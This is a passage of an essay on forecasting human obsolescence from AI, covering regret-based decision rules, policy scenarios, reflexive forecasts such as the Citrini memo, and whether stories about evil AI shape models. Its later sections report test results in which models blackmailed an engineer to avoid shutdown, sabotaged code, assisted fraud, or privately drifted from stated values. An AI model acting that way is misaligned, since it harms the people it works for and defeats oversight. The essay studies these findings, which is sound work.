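The main objection to both methods is that people can use them to argue against anything. Someone who fears an AI takeover can imagine humanity's last day in detail, but someone who fears a world without advanced AI can just as easily imagine a child dying of a disease that AI would have cured, or a hostile country building the technology first. Exaggeration has the same problem, since any propagandist can claim to be exaggerating only to make something real easier to see.

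Jonas argued that people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones where humanity's existence is at stake. But this doesn't always settle what to do. I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he could have used the same rule to argue for haste. In Hansson's terms, Jonas's rule fails the test of alternative causes whenever both building the machine and not building it could plausibly end in extinction. Fear can show people what they would hate to lose, but that wouldn't have settled whether to build the machine, because Jonas and Good would both have hated extinction.

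### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a government believes three futures are possible but has no idea how likely each one is. AI progress might stall, people might slowly lose influence, or work might disappear fast. The government can wait, or it can prepare by setting up an income scheme and making sure officials can still do their jobs without AI. The results in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

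| | AI progress stalls | People slowly lose influence | Work disappears fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of waiting | 10 | 2 | 0 | |
| Result of preparing | 8 | 6 | 5 | |
| Regret after waiting | 0 | 4 | 5 | **5** |
| Regret after preparing | 2 | 0 | 0 | **2** |

Regret is the difference between the result the government gets and the best result it could have had in that future. If work disappears fast, a government that waited gets 0 when it could have had 5, so its regret is 5. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who lack probabilities should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing.

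Even a rough probability can add something. Let $p$ be the chance that AI progress stalls, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. Waiting then yields 1 on average if progress doesn't stall, and preparing yields 5.5. Waiting is better only if

$$10p + 1(1-p) > 8p + 5.5(1-p)$$

which works out as $p > 4.5/6.5$, or about 69 per cent. Ministers who can't agree whether the chance of a stall is 20 or 60 per cent don't need to settle the argument, because they should prepare in either case.

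Betz also discusses a rule that considers only the best and worst results and weights them by how optimistic the decision-maker is. If the best result gets weight $\beta$, waiting scores $10\beta$ and preparing scores $8\beta + 5(1-\beta)$. Waiting scores higher only if $\beta$ is above about 71 per cent, so a government would have to be quite optimistic to choose it.

These rules agree because the invented numbers favour preparing. If preparing were so expensive that it yielded 4 when progress stalled, its largest regret would be 6, and the regret rule would favour waiting. A single number for a whole country also doesn't show who benefits. A result of 8 might mean that everybody does fairly well, or that shareholders do very well and clerks don't.

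"Preparing" also covers measures that may work against each other. An income scheme would help if work disappeared quickly. But if people were slowly losing influence, monthly payments might make them more dependent on the state. A more careful version of the table would list the income scheme and the training of officials in separate rows.

Betz, drawing on Hansson, notes that deciding which futures count as possible can influence the result as much as the choice of rule. The list of options also matters, which should worry anyone who relies on regret. Suppose an adviser suggests a third option, a crash programme to put today's AI into every office, which would yield 15 if progress stalled and 0 otherwise. The largest regrets are now 5 for waiting, 7 for preparing and 6 for the crash programme. The rule rejects the new option but switches from preparing to waiting, although the payoffs for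 those two have not changed.

Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, developed a more thorough approach called robust decision-making. They run a policy through very many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to fix it. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none of them. For example, if a government needs a result of at least 4, preparing is good enough in all three futures and waiting in only one. The method still can't test a policy against conditions that nobody included in the simulations.

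### What governments can do with scenarios

CFG's *AI Preparedness* looks for robust policies for Europe. The think tank began with more than forty policies and asked evaluators how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each one was, and how well it would perform in CFG's five AI scenarios. These range from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. The evaluators also stated how confident they were in each policy and chose their top ten. CFG kept twenty policies and flagged those for which at least three evaluators saw serious risks in particular scenarios.

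The twenty policies include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend essential infrastructure against cyberattacks, and protecting tax revenue in case AI displaces workers. The tax reform is the most relevant to obsolescence, and CFG classes it as long-term. CFG also explains how a policy's value varies across scenarios. For example, it considers a unified European capital market critical if a few firms dominate AI or if the United States and China race each other, but less urgent if progress slows.

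The robustness of these policies is a matter of opinion, since CFG wrote the scenarios itself and relied on evaluators' judgements. Policies that look good in every future also tend to be ones that people already wanted. Half of the twenty are not specific to AI, and European politicians have called for a unified capital market for years. CFG preferred feasible policies to those that are politically difficult or suit only one scenario, so the list may leave out the policies people would need most in the worst future. CFG also warns that partial implementation could undermine the whole plan, so even a plan that works in all five futures could fail because it needs 27 governments to carry out most of it.

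Sarma and colleagues advise American policymakers to treat AI as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They also recommend triggers, which are observations a government names in advance as reasons to rethink its plans. For example, they recommend that governments reconsider their assumptions about slow progress if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

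AI could reach the software trigger of two working weeks, or 80 hours, between early and late 2027 if each doubling takes four to seven months. Eighty hours is about 2.3 doublings beyond METR's May 2026 estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos. AI would still have only an even chance of completing each task of that length. A trigger is useful only if officials have already decided what to do when AI reaches it.

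Sarma and his co-authors suggest that AI's capabilities should trigger safety measures, while changes for workers can wait for visible effects such as job losses. Waiting is risky if wages can collapse as suddenly as they do in Korinek and Suh's model. It may be even riskier when humans are losing influence, because they might not notice until it was too late to respond.

The RAND researchers also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A minister who hears that some disaster has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that. She would learn more from two forecasts, one assuming that her government adopts a policy and one assuming that it doesn't. Even these can mislead her. Governments are more likely to pass emergency laws when things are already going badly, so forecasters may see more danger in the futures with such laws even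 if the laws help. She has to ask them what the policy would change, with everything else as it is now.

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method called conditional trees for finding good early questions. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change her mind about a distant outcome. The interviewer then asks what she would want to know next if that event happened and if it didn't, and adds a branch to the tree for each answer.

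The best questions are sometimes the less dramatic ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that people will have lost most of their influence by 2060, and considers two events that might happen by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Her forecast if it happens | Her forecast if it doesn't | Average change in her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control of a small country | 1% | 80% | 19.4% | 1.2 points |
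| A city tries to take planning decisions back from AI and can't | 30% | 34% | 14% | 8.4 points |

The seizure of a country would change her mind far more, but she will almost certainly learn nothing from waiting for it. The city is the better indicator because she learns something whichever answer she gets.

For a study published in 2024, the institute interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters and collected 75 questions about the danger from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answers about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions due to be answered in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The panel was small, and its members were judging how much an answer would change their own forecasts, which could still become less accurate.

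## Do these forecasts change the future they describe?

A published forecast about jobs or governments, unlike one about an eclipse, can change the events it describes, because the people it concerns can read it and act differently. This effect is called reflexivity.

### Bank runs and the year-2000 bug

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because people expect it to. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to collapse, and its customers rush to take out their savings. The bank can't pay them all because it has lent most of the money to others. Jedlička uses the example to argue that people will react to what they believe AI will do to them, whether or not they are right.

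Some forecasts fulfil themselves in useful ways. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and the chip industry later planned its research around the trend. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying that the trend had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the trend. Joy and Moravec based their dates for intelligent machines on this trend, so they were partly relying on the industry's determination to keep it going. Forecasts of AGI could work in the same way, because investors who expect it by 2030 pay for the data centres and researchers that make that date more likely.

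A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned in the 1990s that computers in banks, power stations and hospitals might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

Many people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated, and many engineers replied that the repairs had prevented failures. There is some evidence for each view. Programmers found and fixed real faults before the deadline, but Italy and other countries that started late and spent much less also had few serious problems. Those countries may have depended less on old computers, and they could use software that companies elsewhere had already corrected.

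### Scoring a warning that worked

To see how this spoils scoring, suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of serious failures if nobody repairs the programs, and a 3 per cent chance if people do. She also thinks it is 95 per cent likely that they will. Her overall forecast is

$$P(\text{failures}) = 0.95 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.60 \approx 0.06$$

Newspapers print only her 60 per cent figure. People make the repairs, nothing fails, and her Brier score on the printed number is 0.36, where 0 is perfect. A colleague who said there was a 1 per cent chance of failures, with or without repairs, scores 0.0001. Anyone who chose an adviser by these scores would choose the colleague, though following his advice might have caused the disaster.

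The forecaster would do better to publish both conditional forecasts: a 60 per cent chance of disaster without repairs and a 3 per cent chance with them. Once people make the repairs, only the 3 per cent forecast can be scored. This protects good forecasters whose warnings are heeded, but it also lets bad ones claim that people listened whenever a predicted disaster fails to arrive. She therefore has to say in advance what would count as a response.

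A forecast of what will happen if nobody responds can still be tested in places where nobody does. If a hundred firms skip the repairs, an observer can count how many suffer failures, although the comparison is imperfect because firms with little to fix are the most likely to skip them. With AI, this could work for forecasts of job losses, since some countries will restrict automation and others won't. It can't work for forecasts of a global takeover, because there is only one world to observe.

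Another approach is to allow for the response in the published number. Suppose the risk is 60 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads governments to reduce it by half a point. Publishing 60 per cent brings the risk down to 30, so the forecast is too high. Publishing 20 per cent brings it down to only 50, so the forecast is too low. The forecast that comes true is the solution of

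$$p = 60 - 0.5p$$

which is 40 per cent. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that pollsters can always in principle find such a number for an election, as long as small changes in the published forecast don't make voters' behaviour jump. But the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and for human obsolescence nobody does.

### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic disaster. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the scenario in the Fortune article *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. In the scenario, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more computing power, which lets them dismiss more people. By June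 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38 per cent.

The crisis spreads through debt. Well-paid professionals, who had always been safe borrowers, can no longer repay their mortgages. Software companies also default, because their clients use AI to build their own programs instead of paying for subscriptions. The economy produces what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary consumers.

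American shares fell sharply the next day. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason for the selling, although Citrini had clearly said it was not a prediction. Another commentary, on TheStreet Pro, noted that the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. It agreed that those efforts hurt the market but attributed more of the damage to fear of AI. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) reported falls in the shares of major technology and financial firms. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the week's dip may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

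We can only guess how much of that Monday's fall the memo caused, because we can't know how the market would have moved without it. Investors had already sold shares several times over the previous year because of worries about AI. The falls at technology and financial firms fit the memo somewhat better than they fit tariffs, which mainly hurt companies that trade in goods. But any other reason for investors to worry more about AI could also explain those falls.

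Investors could have sold without believing the story. Suppose the memo raised an investor's estimate of the chance of a 38 per cent crash from 2 per cent to 5 per cent. Her expected loss would grow by a little over 1 per cent of her holdings. If most investors raised their estimates by that much, prices would fall by about 1 per cent, which is a bad day for a whole market. Others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to.

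Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wrote the fullest reply. He pointed out that economists struggle to forecast job growth two months ahead. Job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year, and daily use of generative AI at work was stable. He also argued that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, even if the technology improves very quickly. Replacing office workers on the memo's scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and if computing power became more expensive than human labour, companies would stop replacing people.

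Flight's figures describe early 2026, so they can't show what will happen by 2028. Hiring could also look healthy shortly before a collapse, as it does in Korinek and Suh's model. Flight's argument about computing costs and the argument from comparative advantage both depend on AI staying scarce.

He is more persuasive about demand. Total spending would collapse only if wages disappeared and the owners of AI left their profits idle. In practice, people spend profits, reinvest them or pay tax on them. This reassures investors more than workers, because a dismissed engineer can still lose her house even if the owners' spending on data centres keeps total spending up.

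Lichtenberg reports that the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who had criticized the memo, later discussed how a milder version of its scenario might happen. The analyst Paul Kedrosky had written to him about the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, told Armstrong that he thinks Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. If he is right, workers could miss out on most of the gains from AI for decades, even without a crash.

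The memo was about mass layoffs. It probably moved share prices, but there is no good evidence that it caused any layoffs. It could have caused some if lenders had read it and refused credit to software companies, and those companies had then laid off staff. It could also have prevented layoffs, for example by persuading a government to tax automation. Payroll figures up to June 2026 showed no general loss of jobs.

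### "AI 2027" in Washington

In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same.

In the scenario, fear of a Chinese rival is one of the main reasons people keep using a system they don't trust. A politician who finds the story convincing could therefore decide to negotiate with China, or decide that the United States has to win. If readers mostly draw the second conclusion, the scenario could speed up the race it warns about. Vance's remark shows that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it changed any policy.

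Kokotajlo has also reached officials through other people's reports. He gave feedback on CFG's scenarios for Europe and later on the review that Sarma and colleagues wrote for American policymakers.

### Disruption before the technology arrives

Jedlička, who criticised accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out organised resistance, thinks expectations of AI could cause a crisis. Jedlička proposes the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in how society works, caused by people expecting a technological singularity, a threshold in AI development beyond which change becomes very rapid. People might argue over what AI means, form movements for and against it, and force governments to act before the technology exists.

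The break could happen even if superintelligence is never built, because people may act on the expectation of it. Students might avoid a profession they expect machines to take over, leaving too few accountants or radiologists. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres. Such reactions could also delay the technology or change its direction, which is why Jedlička expects the future to have more branches than most scenarios show.

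The idea is plausible, since bank runs show that expectations can do damage quickly. But if almost any unrest about AI counts as a sign of a social singularity, it will be hard to tell whether Jedlička is right. In the Citrini episode, expectations disrupted a market for a few days, which is far less serious than a break in society. A good test would separate fear of future AI from the effects of current AI. For instance, researchers could compare protests or career choices in towns where people have heard similar news but local employers use AI to very different degrees.

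### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including forecasts of human obsolescence and stories in which AI deceives people or seizes power. If a model learns from this text how an AI system is supposed to behave, the forecasts and stories could become partly self-fulfilling.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

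The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable and a harmful action. They based one scenario on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the second set.

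| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help. Roughly 50,000 novels' worth of documents about bad AI raised the rate by only six points in the situations they covered, and not at all in others. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by more than that, but the filter also took out neutral and favourable text, so this doesn't show that the frightening stories had raised it.

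Companies also train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about good AI still chose them least often. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

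These models were far less capable than the best current systems, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. Training was too expensive to repeat, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

In 2025 tests built on fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blamed gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved the way it expected an AI character to, based on expectations it had "most likely" learned from science fiction.

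News reports put more of the blame on the stories. Euronews ran *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026), and Ars Technica ran *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. Anthropic encouraged this by saying publicly that the main source of the behavior was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

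*Teaching Claude why* reports that Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent by adding stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. This doesn't show that bad examples caused the blackmail, because good examples could help whatever the cause. Kutasov and colleagues do have one piece of more direct evidence. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had another name, perhaps because it was relying more on what it had read about AI in general.

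Later training can also undo what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a much larger model about a fictional shipping business whose charter sometimes required it to pass over the cheapest crew. They then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13 per cent.

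The model still endorsed the charter when the researchers asked about it, so an interviewer would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Even so, their result suggests that neither *AI 2027* nor a collection of inspiring stories will have much effect on a model if its later training strongly rewards something else.

Writers therefore have little reason to keep quiet about dangerous AI. A warning might make models slightly worse, but people can't guard against dangers that nobody has described. AI companies can also leave specific texts out of their training data. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, though, adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI.

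### Do such forecasts distract people from present harm?

Some critics worry more about the effect on human readers. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They argue that talk of extinction works like hype, because it attracts attention with enormous stakes and little evidence. They share Nordmann's complaint that such arguments start with an "if" and soon treat it as fact. Meanwhile, they say lawmakers neglect the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups.

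Bareis and colleagues show that warnings about AI have reached politicians. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks, but the governor vetoed it. Their claim that the investor Marc Andreessen helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy is doubtful, since Andreessen has publicly attacked these fears as a moral panic.

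The review's criticism of the papers is often fair. Some authors treat consciousness as the point at which people lose control, and one expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Neither *AI 2027* nor the gradual disempowerment hypothesis requires machines to be conscious. The review covers neither, because its authors searched for papers in September 2024 and excluded work that wasn't peer-reviewed, though they acknowledge that such work dominates the debate.

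A related argument is that AI has done none of the things a takeover would require. On this view, no system has kept improving itself without people or shown strategic awareness of its own, and nobody has found dangerous aims that developers couldn't correct. The claim about self-improvement is still strictly true, though Sarma and colleagues report that AI is automating a growing part of AI research.

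The second claim is harder to maintain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in tests. Anthropic has also reported that Claude took unintended actions during evaluations and in the company's internal work. A model that behaved this way with real access could do real damage, even though models in tests may only be acting out a familiar story, as a sceptic might argue.

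The critics' third claim has stronger support, because every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. However, Anthropic says its checks still can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence against a story like *AI 2027*, in which the disaster comes later.

An investment bubble may be inflating expectations of AI, as some critics say. But investors paid far too much for internet companies in the late 1990s, and the internet still transformed shopping and newspapers.

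Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether frightening stories about AI make people care less about its present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

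This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But reading a few headlines is different from following the news for years, and members of the public don't have to divide up a budget. A regulator with ten investigators can't assign all of them to both biased hiring software and the risk of an AI takeover. To find out whether work on one crowds out work on the other, researchers would have to track staff, research grants and parliamentary time, and check whether the total grows when politicians become alarmed.

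Some critics want to limit a few companies' control over computing power. That control is also the starting point of one obsolescence scenario, in which a small elite no longer needs everyone else. A law limiting it could help whether or not AI ever made people obsolete.

### Who gains, and is it true?

Many people gain from forecasts about AI. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end civilisation may attract investors, and a safety organisation may attract donors. Citrini gained a lot of publicity from its forecast. Sceptics can have interests too, because a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if lawmakers think the danger is imaginary.

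A forecaster's interests don't show whether a forecast is true, but they do affect how much a reader should learn from it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will soon do most office work, and an AI company then predicts that it will. If the company was 90 per cent likely to predict this were it true, and 80 per cent likely were it false, her estimate should rise only to about 22 per cent. Suppose instead that the prediction came from a union that would much rather believe the opposite, and that was 60 per cent likely to make it were it true and 10 per cent likely were it false. Her estimate should then rise from 20 to 60 per cent.

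The company's interest is a reason to give its prediction little weight, but not to believe the opposite. She would be wrong to lower her estimate below 20 per cent because the company stood to gain. She can also set aside the prediction and examine the evidence behind it. Flight's figure for software job advertisements, for example, is right or wrong regardless of whether Citadel Securities profits from it.
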